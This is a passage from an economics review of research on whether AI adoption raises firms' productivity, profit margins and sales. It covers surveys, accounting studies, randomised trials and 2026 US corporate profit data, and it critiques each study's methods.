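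*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the business association Eurochambres, also found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries in 2021–2025. Country-level evidence is weaker because many other things that affect productivity changed over the same years.

Payroll records suggest that executives may underestimate the effect on jobs. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm with its own earlier employment path. By late 2025, adopters had fallen behind that path by 11% more than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying more off. Executives may not think of a job they never advertised as an effect of AI. If these firms kept up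 their output, their labour productivity rose considerably, but payroll records don't measure output.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Who answered, and when | What counts as using AI | Productivity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any of several technologies, from language models to robotics | Sales per employee up 0.29% over three years, across all firms |
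| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US financial executives, near the end of 2025 | Any spending on AI | Revenue per employee up 0.6% in 2025; perceived gain about 1.7–2.1% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses in a Census Bureau survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in at least one business function | Firms with broader use perform better |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | About 12,000 EU firms a year, 2019 to 2024 | Big data analytics or AI in part of the business | Revenue per employee 4% higher at adopters |

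Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how surveys measure it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US firms used AI, while Bonney and colleagues, using a Census Bureau survey, put the figure at 18% in the same months. The Census Bureau survey gives all firms equal weight, regardless of size. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the share rose to 32%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues could also choose from a longer list of technologies, including robotics and visual content creation.

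Adoption has risen since. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census Bureau figures up to October 2026, when about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24% of those with 20 to 49. Other measures are higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses in transaction data from Ramp, a payments company, paid for AI in September. A looser definition of adoption includes more light users, so it should lower the average gain per adopter. This may be one reason Aldasoro and colleagues found a gain of 4%, about ten times the 0.4% that the executives' answers imply for users.

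The wording of the productivity question matters too. In November 2026, the New Zealand government published a survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, 52% of which used AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) says that almost 60% of users reported an increase in worker productivity from AI, while nearly 90% reported no change in overall employment. In the four-country survey, only about one user in six reported any effect on productivity. The New Zealand survey is more recent, but the wording probably explains more of the difference, because a manager can truthfully say that staff work faster even if sales per employee haven't changed.

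Productivity measures that use revenue are affected by changes in prices. If AI lets the same staff produce 4% more and competition lowers the price by 3%, revenue per employee rises by only about 0.9%. The firm is 4% more productive, but customers have received most of the benefit. For a study of profit, revenue per employee is arguably more useful than output because it includes the effect of the price cut. Yotzov and colleagues tried to remove the effect of prices by asking executives about the volume of sales, though some may have reported revenue instead. Aldasoro and colleagues compared firms in the same country, sector and year, so a price cut that affected all of them equally would not change the estimated gap between them.

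Revenue includes money that firms pass on to suppliers. When Aldasoro and colleagues instead used value added, which deducts bought-in goods and services, the estimated productivity gain fell from about 4% to 3.4%. Payments for software and computing could explain the drop, but the difference is well within the statistical error.

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined small sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into its sellers' business software. Compared with similar sellers, adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6%, and they spent less staff time per order. As with earlier IT, some of an adopter's extra sales may come from its rivals, but the product categories where buyers and sellers had known least about each other also attracted more new sellers and products, which suggests that AI enlarged the market. These sellers had annual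 sales below 5 million yuan and used tools designed for their main tasks, so AI probably affected far more of their work than it does in a typical company.

Gains of that size are not yet visible in the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the US evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, mostly in June 2026. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity growth still appeared small. US productivity growth had recently picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

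## Do firms that adopt AI earn higher margins?

Average productivity gains this small would be hard to see in profit margins, but a few firms could still be gaining a lot. Studies that look for such firms in company accounts have conflicting results. In the most favourable study, net profit margins are 12.6 or 15 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when a large US firm outside the technology sector has built AI deeply into its business. Other studies find no clear change, or a large fall in profit. None of these studies establishes that AI caused the difference, and the largest estimates in both directions are probably too big to be the effect of AI.

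### Why profit might fall first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why a valuable technology can look disappointing for years. The paper is about general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread to most industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To use one well, a firm has to train its staff, redesign its processes and develop managers who understand the technology. The firm pays for this work immediately but benefits later.

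Brynjolfsson and colleagues' theory is about how economists measure productivity. Employees who spend a month learning a new system create something of lasting value, but statisticians count their hours as an input and record no output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms build up this hidden capital. Later it is too high, because the hidden capital helps produce goods but isn't counted as an input. Plotted over time, the error is J-shaped, and it fades once investment in hidden capital settles at a steady rate. In the version published in 2021, they estimated that counting the hidden capital linked to computer hardware and software would raise US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

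Company accounts treat training in much the same way, so profit can follow a J-curve too. Suppose the illustrative firm, with revenue of 100 and profit of 10, spends 2 on training and redesign in one year, and this adds 1 to its profit in each of the next four years. The accounts record the 2 as an immediate cost, so profit is 8 in the first year and 11 in each later year. If the firm could record the 2 as an asset and spread the cost over the four years that benefit, profit would be 10 in the first year and 10.5 in each later year. Total profit over the five years is 52 either way, but it dips in the first year only when the 2 is recorded as an immediate cost.

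A firm may also lose output while it adopts AI, for example because a new production line keeps stopping. Different accounting would not remove this loss.

The J-curve makes early results hard to interpret, because a project that will never pay off also begins with costs and no benefits. To show a J-curve in profit, researchers therefore have to follow the same firms until their profit rises above its starting level.

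### Early losses in US factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used confidential US Census Bureau data to look for a J-curve in manufacturing. In a 2021 survey, before language models were widely used, about 23% of plants reported using some form of AI, such as machine vision for quality control or software that forecasts sales. The researchers gave each plant an index of AI use. Among some 28,500 plants, an index one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical plant's distance from the average) was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity and no clear difference in profit, after adjusting for size, industry, other digital technology, management practices and capital.

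Well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison could understate the damage from AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a plant's performance only by changing how much AI it uses. In their survey, about 12% of plants reported that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI. The instrument was the absence of that answer. Most plant managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so their employers had probably not hired them for their knowledge of AI.

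Plants that did not report a lack of expertise had an AI index 0.08 standard deviations higher than the others, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. If the extra AI caused the whole difference, an increase of a full standard deviation would cause a loss many times larger. After accounting for capital, the estimated fall in total factor productivity is 44%. The estimated fall in profit is $11.3 million, roughly what the average plant earned in a year.

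McElheran and colleagues do not present these losses as typical. The estimates apply only to plants that would use a lot of AI if they already had the expertise, but not otherwise, which are about 3% of the sample. Even for those plants, the figures look too large. The method divides a small difference in productivity by a small difference in AI use, which multiplies any error by about twelve. If plants with no expertise gap were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, that alone would produce an apparent AI loss of around 11%. For example, managers may notice a lack of AI expertise only after seriously considering AI, in which case the plants that report the problem would tend to be the more ambitious ones.

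McElheran and colleagues checked the instrument in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant, where having the expertise made no detectable difference to AI use. If the instrument is sound, the expertise should make no difference to productivity there either, and they found no significant difference. But the margins of error are wide enough to include the 6% gap from the full sample, so the check is only weak evidence that the instrument is sound.

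The other approach uses weaker statistical tools but gives more believable numbers. It compares each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with the same firm in 2012, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with sales 2.6% lower and productivity 1.9% lower than the firm's inputs would predict. Profit was about $4 million lower, against an average of $19.5 million, though this result was only borderline significant.

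McElheran and colleagues followed the firms to 2021. Those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the four years, by 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in labour productivity for each standard deviation of AI use. These gains look much smaller than the earlier losses, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The later figures also cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they are probably too favourable. The study is decent evidence that early industrial AI was disruptive, especially in older plants, and it shows some recovery in growth. It has no later figure for profit, so it does not show whether profit recovered.

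### Higher margins at large US companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, have the most favourable results. They study 510 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between 2016 and 2025. They took every paragraph that mentions AI from each company's annual report to the SEC and had a language model score the company from 1 to 5:

- **1:** The report gives no evidence that the company currently uses AI.
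- **2:** The company is exploring AI or preparing to use it.
- **3:** AI is part of specific products or processes, but the report does not emphasise financial effects. The paper calls this the pilot phase.
- **4:** The company uses AI in production and expects explicit financial results, such as cost savings.
- **5:** AI is a core part of the company's strategy and financial performance, and is deeply embedded across the business.

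In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two thirds of these high scorers were technology firms.

Yu and colleagues estimated how a firm's net profit margin varies with its score. Their regression includes firm fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between companies, such as the higher margins that some industries always earn, and year fixed effects, which remove anything that affects all companies in the same year. The estimates therefore rely on comparing each firm's margins across years when its score differed. A stricter version compares firms only with others in the same sector and year, which also removes sector-wide changes such as a good year for banks.

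| AI score, compared with a score of 1 | Non-technology firms | Non-technology firms, same sector and year | Technology firms | Technology firms, same sector and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.7 | −1.6 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −2.7 | −1.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| 4 | +2.4 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| 5 | +12.6 | +15.0 | +5.0 | +2.6 |

Outside the technology sector, piloting AI is associated with a net profit margin 2.7 percentage points lower, and deep integration with one 12.6 points higher. Both differences are statistically significant. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve. In the stricter version of the analysis, however, the lower margin for pilots is no longer significant, so most of the case for a J-curve depends on the estimate for firms that scored 5.

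The 12.6-point estimate comes from changes over time within very few companies. Yu and colleagues count only 19 non-technology firms at the top score and say that comparing this group's average margin with the others' is not meaningful. In a comparison without firm fixed effects, these firms had margins 2.9 points lower than firms that scored 1, though the difference was not significant.

With so few firms, one unusual case can matter a great deal, and Yu and colleagues keep every firm in their main margin estimates. Net margins in the full sample go as low as −854%, which can happen when a company has large losses and little revenue. If each of the 19 firms counted equally, a single firm whose margin rose by 240 points would produce the whole result. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with the ratio of stock market value to book value. Deep integration outside the technology sector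 seemed to go with a 23% lower ratio, but this shrank to 13% after they removed two companies, Align Technology and Paycom, that had lost value for other reasons.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The average net margin in the sample was about 12%, so a gain of 12.6 points would roughly double it. To gain that much from labour savings, the illustrative firm would have to cut its payroll by almost a third, which would raise revenue per employee by nearly half if pay rates stayed the same. Yet Yu and colleagues found that revenue per employee was almost unchanged at deeply integrated non-technology firms and about 4% lower at firms with scores of 2 or 3. The deeply integrated firms had about 20% more employees than when they scored 1, so they had been growing. Growth alone can raise margins by spreading overheads over more sales. AI may have helped these firms grow, or they may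 have invested in AI because they were growing and could afford it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem of reverse causation and describe their estimates as correlations. They add that using the previous year's AI score would only partly solve it, because a firm may adopt AI when it expects good years ahead.

The scoring creates another, possibly more serious problem because it partly measures success. A firm scores 5 only if its annual report presents AI as central to its financial performance. Suppose two insurers build AI equally deeply into their claims departments, but it raises profits at only one. That insurer is more likely to credit AI in its report and score 5, while the other might score 3. Firms with the top score would then tend to have higher margins even if AI made no difference to margins on average.

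Scores based on company reports can also miss real use, or change when only the wording does. Apple scores 1 in every year of the study, although it announced AI features at its developer conference in June 2025. Aptiv, which makes car components, scores 5 in 2019 and 2020 but 1 in 2023. Aptiv seems unlikely to have removed deeply embedded AI in three years. To validate the scores, Yu and colleagues showed that industry averages agree well with Census Bureau survey data and with Ramp's payments data. But that test provides little evidence that the scores are right for individual firms, which a regression with firm fixed effects relies on.

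The paper describes the 5-point gain from deep integration at technology firms as significant. But its table gives standard errors only for the two components of that total, the effect for non-technology firms and the difference between the two groups. If the estimates for the two groups are roughly independent, the standard error for technology firms is about 3 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. The 2.6-point gain in the stricter version is even weaker. Many technology firms also sell AI or the equipment it runs on, so even a real gain might come from selling AI instead of using it.

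### Studies that find no gain, or a fall

In *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?*, a July 2026 draft, Li, Tao and colleagues found no link between signs of AI adoption and margins. The study is a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Larridin, a company that scores businesses on their use of AI. The researchers combined Larridin's January 2026 scores for about 500 large US companies with measures of their own, such as how specifically a company's annual report describes its AI. They then looked at results for the next financial quarter, usually January to March 2026.

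None of the measures was significantly linked to the change in operating margin over the previous year, a figure available for about 345 companies. Extreme values are less likely to distort this result than the one from Yu and colleagues, because Li and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end. But the result covers only one quarter and concerns changes in margins, so a company that raised its margin with AI in 2023 and kept it there would show no change in 2026.

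Li and colleagues did find a link with sales growth. Companies with the most specific descriptions of AI had revenue growth 8.0 percentage points higher than those with the vaguest, after adjustments for sector, size and earlier growth. In a smaller sample of 196 companies with complete data, the difference was 6.1 points and not statistically significant. If the link is real, profit may have risen even though margins didn't. A company that grows its revenue from 100 to 108 and keeps a 10% margin earns 10.8 instead of 10. The benefit would have come through sales, as it did with the profit gains from earlier IT. But fast-growing companies may simply have more AI projects to describe.

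The data don't establish the draft's conclusion that AI currently works through growth and not through lower costs. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* notes that the study did not directly measure individual types of cost or job cuts. An unchanged margin does not rule out lower labour costs, since in the worked example AI spending and lower prices offset the whole payroll saving.

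*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) has a much larger sample, with 13,331 listed firms in more than 90 countries from 2010 to 2025. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors and analysts, for statements that the company was using or investing in AI. The model's answers agreed with human labels for 87% of 500 test sentences. The study counts a firm as an adopter once it made such statements in two quarters in a row.

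Adopters were larger than other firms to begin with, so Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 of them with firms in the same sector that had similar size, growth and margins but never became adopters. They measured profit by the EBITDA margin, which is close to the operating margin but does not deduct depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment and software that a firm owns.

Over the three years after adoption, the margin rose by 0.6 points relative to the matched firms, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to 2.6. The interval seems to rule out a very large average gain, but it is too wide to distinguish a half-point gain like the illustrative firm's from no gain. The result also doesn't directly contradict Yu and colleagues, whose 12.6 points apply to a few firms with unusually deep use of AI.

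The estimated effect on margins was −0.4 points before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and +2.2 points afterwards. The later estimate is borderline significant. In the later period, adopters' employment also grew 0.7 points a year more slowly than at the matched firms, and their revenue per employee grew 1.6 points faster, which is also borderline significant. This is what one would expect if newer AI was starting to save labour. However, the margins of adopters and matched firms were already moving apart before adoption, so part of the 2.2 points may not be due to AI. Rice and Guerrini add that rising interest rates and general cost-cutting after 2022 could also have affected the results.

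The most negative estimate comes from banking. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and estimated that adopting generative AI reduced return on equity by 428 basis points and return on assets by 46 basis points. Return on equity measures profit relative to shareholders' capital, so the first figure does not mean that profit margins fell by 4.28 points. The two estimates are consistent for a bank whose equity is about 11% of its assets, which is fairly normal.

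Kikuchi attributes the fall to spending on chips, data scientists and AI infrastructure, but that would require implausibly high spending. For a bank with $10 billion in assets and 1,500 employees, 46 basis points is $46 million a year, or about $31,000 per employee. The median smaller firm surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. Banks may well spend more, but probably not 80 times as much.

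The way Kikuchi identifies adopters could explain why the estimate is so large. A bank counts as an adopter if its SEC filings contain generative AI keywords, which may appear only in a warning about risk. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) found that only 13% of AI passages in US company filings from 2023 to 2025 described actual use, down from 26% in 2017 to 2022. Kikuchi may therefore be comparing banks that write about AI with banks that don't.

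Kikuchi compared the adopters with a weighted mix of other banks whose earlier profits had followed a similar path, and treated ChatGPT's release as the event that triggered adoption. But the release gave every bank access at the same time, and each bank still chose whether to use AI. Interest rates were also rising quickly in those months, which hurt some banks much more than others. If the banks that mentioned AI were more exposed to higher rates, the method would wrongly attribute the damage to AI.

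Kikuchi also reports a fall of 517 basis points at smaller banks and 129 at larger ones. The smaller group is the bottom quarter by size in the abstract but the bottom 75% in the introduction. The introduction is probably right, because an overall fall of 428 requires smaller banks to make up about 77% of the total. AI projects may well have reduced some banks' profits at first, but 428 basis points is not a reliable estimate of how much.

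### What would show that AI raised margins

In all of these studies, firms decided for themselves whether to use AI, and their reasons may also have affected their profits. Researchers can best avoid this problem by giving AI to randomly chosen firms, as some trials with small businesses have done. Large companies would be unlikely to accept this, but a software supplier could release an AI feature to its business customers in random order over two years, and researchers could compare the early customers with those still waiting. A supplier could also offer a discount by lottery. Winning the lottery would be a better instrumental variable than managers' answers about expertise, because it is unrelated to how well a plant is run.

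Researchers would also need better data, such as billing or usage records, because annual reports and earnings calls do not show what firms actually do with AI. They would have to deduct the cost of the AI from operating profit and follow firms long enough to get past any initial dip.

A trial would also need a lot of firms. Net margins in Yu and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A trial would need almost 10,000 firms with AI and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect from a single year's margins. If researchers limited extreme values so that the standard deviation fell to 10 points, about 1,600 firms in each group would be enough, but detecting a half-point effect would require four times as many. Adjusting for each firm's past margins would reduce these numbers, but 500 companies are probably still too few to detect gains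 as large as most productivity studies suggest.

Even a good trial could give a misleading answer if the firms in it compete with each other. In the earlier example of four competing firms, suppose two have the new tool. Their margin is 16.7% and their rivals' is 9.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. Once all four have it, the margin is 14.1%, only 2.3 points more than before the tool existed. Comparing the two groups exaggerates the lasting gain because the firms with the tool took sales from those without it. To measure how much of the gain remains after everyone has adopted AI, researchers would have to randomise whole markets, for example by giving an AI tool to every estate agent in some towns and to none in others.

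## What do randomised trials show about sales and profits?

Randomised trials assign AI by chance, so stronger firms cannot choose it more often, as they may have in the studies of margins. If results for the groups with and without AI later differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause. Two of the three main trials with financial results found higher sales. The third measured both revenue and profit and found no clear change in either on average.

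Few trials measure profit, partly because a large company has only one set of accounts. If half of its customers see an AI chatbot, the company can compare what the two halves spend. But the same warehouses, engineers and AI contract serve both halves, so it can't easily compare the profit it makes on them. Even *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which randomised visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026, compares revenue per visitor with and without an AI sales agent.

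Other trials measure only the work itself. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant for customer-service staff on Alibaba's shopping platform led to faster service and higher ratings. Neither result shows whether Alibaba spent less or sold more. Researchers can get closer to measuring profit by randomising whole businesses, but so far they have mostly done this with very small firms and startups.

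### Seven uses of AI at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at a large international shopping platform that sells its own goods and those of independent sellers. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. It randomly assigned customers (or products, in the test of Google advertisements) to the AI version or its usual practice.

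| Use of AI | Sample | Length | Usual practice | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | 44,614 customers | Two months | Automatic message that no service is available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | 1.8 million customers | Nine days per language | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | One week per language | Human-written text, or none | Sales up 2.1% |
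| Marketing messages to phones | 13.7 million customers | One day | Standard messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%, not significant |
| Titles of Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | Twelve days | Human-written titles | Sales down 4.5%, not significant |
| Disputing chargebacks (payments that customers ask to have reversed) | About 30,000 customers | Two months | Outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
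| Translating live customer-service chats | About 200,000 customers | One month | Agents answering in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The platform's own data team supplied the last two results without a measure of statistical significance.

Most of the chatbot's 16.3% sales gain came from answering customers at all. The platform had too few human agents to answer questions before a purchase, so customers in the control group got no help. In a separate comparison, customers who used the chatbot spent 3.7% more than customers served by people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results imply that human agents alone would have raised sales by about 12%, roughly three quarters of the chatbot's gain. Customers spent most when the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to a person: 11.5% more than customers served only by people, though this result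 is borderline significant.

The chatbot's main advantage is probably its cost. It added about 27 cents of sales per customer over the two months, while human agents would have added about 20 cents. If the retailer keeps a fifth of each added dollar after paying for the goods and delivery, that leaves about 5 cents per customer to cover the chatbot, or about 4 cents to cover a human agent. No retailer could employ a person for 4 cents per customer, but software might cost less than 5 cents.

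AI also helped in other cases where the usual practice was poor. The platform tested the search tool in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which its old translation system had served badly. In the English-language test of product descriptions, AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products that had fewer than 50 words of description, but made no significant difference for the others. Advertisements with AI-written titles got fewer views and clicks. The platform had not adapted the model to advertising, and the model removed popular phrases such as "New Arrival".

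The added sales came mainly from more people buying, not from higher prices, which the platform kept the same for both groups. The share of customers who bought something rose by 21.7% with the chatbot, 3.0% with the marketing messages, 1.3% with the descriptions and 1.2% with the search tool. Spending per buyer did not change detectably in any test. For search, though, more than half of the sales gain came from a 1.5% rise in spending per buyer, which may be chance. Product returns did not increase, so customers do not seem to have regretted the extra purchases.

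Fang and colleagues added up the four positive estimates and calculated that AI brings in $4.63 to $5.18 of sales per consumer a year. This is probably too high for a typical customer. They assumed, for instance, that every consumer asks the chatbot a pre-purchase question once every two months. If only one in ten does, the chatbot's contribution falls from $1.64 to about 16 cents. The search tool contributes $2.63, more than half of the total, but that figure comes from applying results for three poorly served languages to all customers. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 cents to $5.13.

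The $5 is also customer spending, not profit. When an independent seller makes the sale, a platform typically keeps only a commission. Fang and colleagues did not have full data on what the platform spent on engineering, running the models or fitting them into its systems. They also left out possible savings on staff, such as the cost of the three to five outsourced workers who had handled chargebacks. The paper was still titled *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* in April 2026. Its newer title, which refers only to sales, describes the evidence better.

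Gains of 2% to 3% could still matter. In the worked example, selling 2% more raised the firm's profit by 5% after AI costs, but those costs were assumed. The platform's requests to AI models grew from about 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than 1 billion a day in mid-2025, which Fang and colleagues think is consistent with returns above the costs. This growth is weak evidence, because managers might also expand AI in the hope of later returns or because competitors are doing so. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third worked there. The platform's managers also chose to test the uses they thought most promising.

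### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomised businesses instead of customers. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. In 2023 they gave 322 of them free access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. The other 318 received a written business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

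The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the trial tested a much weaker model than those available today. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and 275 of the owners with access used it at least once.

The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, which reduces the influence of one unusual week or mistaken answer.

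Average monthly profit rose in both the AI group and the control group, according to Otis and colleagues' online appendix. It rose from about 19,000 to 26,000 Kenyan shillings (37%) in the AI group and from about 20,100 to 25,700 shillings (28%) in the control group, leaving the two almost level. The AI group's increase alone would therefore overstate the benefit of AI.

The estimated average effect on the index was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. For monthly profit, that interval runs from roughly a 7% fall to a 17% rise. So the trial detected no average effect, but it could have missed a gain large enough to matter to most business owners.

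In the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI adviser caused businesses that had performed below the median before the trial to do nearly 10% worse. Those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger because it remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, while the gain was only borderline significant.

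Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, so Otis and colleagues looked at what they did with the advice. Among weaker businesses, about 51% of owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39% of the control group. A lower price reduces profit unless it attracts enough new customers, and advertising costs money whether or not it works. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes specific to their trade, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. The researchers did this analysis to explain a result they already had, so it is more tentative than that result.

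A current model would probably give better advice, and might prompt the owner for their costs before suggesting a discount. The owner would still have to choose which suggestions to follow, so the gap between stronger and weaker businesses could persist. Newer trials may help settle whether it does. The World Bank registered *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* in May 2026. In Chile, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short online course on generative AI and basic business practices, with an end date of October 2026.

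### Teaching startups where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a trial with 515 startups from around the world to test whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where in the business to use it. All the startups therefore had AI. According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, each received about $25,000 in credits and tools from AI suppliers and the same technical training. In weekly workshops, 255 startups studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other 260 followed a standard course on entrepreneurship.

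Startups that studied the AI cases found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside capital, and their demand for labour did not change.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a typical startup's revenue probably did not come close to doubling. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. If the control group averaged $2,000 each, about a dozen additional successes of that size would be enough to raise the other group's average to 1.9 times as much. Gains at the top may still be exactly what investors in startups want.

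The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists revenue and costs as secondary outcomes. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months. The paper's abstract gives results for revenue but not for costs or profit. Seeking less capital suggests that founders expected to spend less or to fund more of their spending from sales. But that is only a plan, and the free credits covered part of the cost of using AI. A startup that finds 44% more uses for AI will probably pay more for it once the credits run out.

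### What the trials leave open

| Trial | Kind of business | Length | Financial outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | One large online retailer | One day to two months | Customer spending | From no detectable change to a 16.3% rise |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 small Kenyan businesses | About two months after access began | Revenue and profit, as reported by owners | No detectable average change; weaker businesses nearly 10% worse, stronger ones perhaps over 15% better |
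| Kim and colleagues | 515 startups | About ten weeks | Revenue | 1.9 times the control group's |

The youngest firms show the largest percentage gain, partly because they start from a small base. A few new customers can double a startup's revenue, whereas a retailer with millions of customers needs a huge number of extra orders to grow by 2%. Startups can also reorganise in days, so the result may not carry over to established companies. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a UK trial of ways to encourage small and medium businesses to use AI, which runs until the end of December 2026. If the encouragement works, it could serve as an instrumental variable, much like a discount assigned by lottery.

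None of the three trials can show what happens when every competitor adopts the same tool. Some customers who bought because the retailer's chatbot answered them would otherwise have bought from another shop. If a chatbot raises one retailer's sales by 16%, and three quarters of the increase comes from rivals, each retailer would gain only 4% once they all have a chatbot, because the sales they take from each other cancel out. Fang and colleagues found no significant change in how much customers bought elsewhere on the same platform, but they had no data on purchases from competitors. The Kenyan businesses and the startups were spread over many places and trades, so few of them would have competed with each other, and their results also mostly reflect an advantage over firms outside the trial.

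Prices had little time to adjust either. The retailer held its own prices fixed, and a test of a few days or weeks is too short for most competitors to notice and respond. The Kenyan owners paid nothing for their adviser and the startups had free credits, so neither trial shows how much of the gain would remain if the businesses paid full price or a supplier raised it.

The short trials could also understate the eventual benefit. The retailer used models from 2023 and 2024. It tested each use separately, so the results leave out any extra gain from combining uses. Its staff had little time to change how they worked.

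## Do AI gains show up in company accounts?

The trials cover small businesses or single uses of AI, so they can't show whether AI has changed large companies' profits. Published accounts show that US companies as a whole made record profits in 2026, but sellers of AI, chips and computing produced about half of the profit growth at large listed companies. Very few companies that use AI have said how much it added to their profit.

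### Record profits, and who earned them

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates the profits of all US corporations, listed or not. Profits from current production rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). They rose by another $206 billion in the third quarter, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Both changes are at annual rates.

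In the blog post *AI and the profits boom*, the economist Michael Roberts (2026) puts second-quarter corporate profits at a record $4.3 trillion a year. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, puts third-quarter profits at $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP). The share averaged around 11% from 2010 to mid-2025. Tully's measure differs slightly from the BEA's headline measure, because it implies a third-quarter rise of about $140 billion instead of $206 billion.

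By Tully's figures, profits grew by $830 billion, or 23%, in the year to the third quarter, while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. Productivity gains at companies that adopted AI seem too small to explain most of this profit growth. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that the gain in revenue per employee was about 0.6% in 2025. If AI had raised all of GDP by that much and companies had kept the entire gain as profit, their profits would have risen by about $200 billion.

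Factors other than AI have raised profits. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, names weaker unions, dominant companies, tariffs, lower corporate tax rates and reduced interest costs in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Tully adds the Iran war, which raised energy producers' profits. Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026) compares profit growth by industry between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026. Profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 270% in the information industry, but many of the increases across industries have little to do with AI. Profits also rose by 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs) and by 590% in fossil fuels, and retail profits more than doubled.

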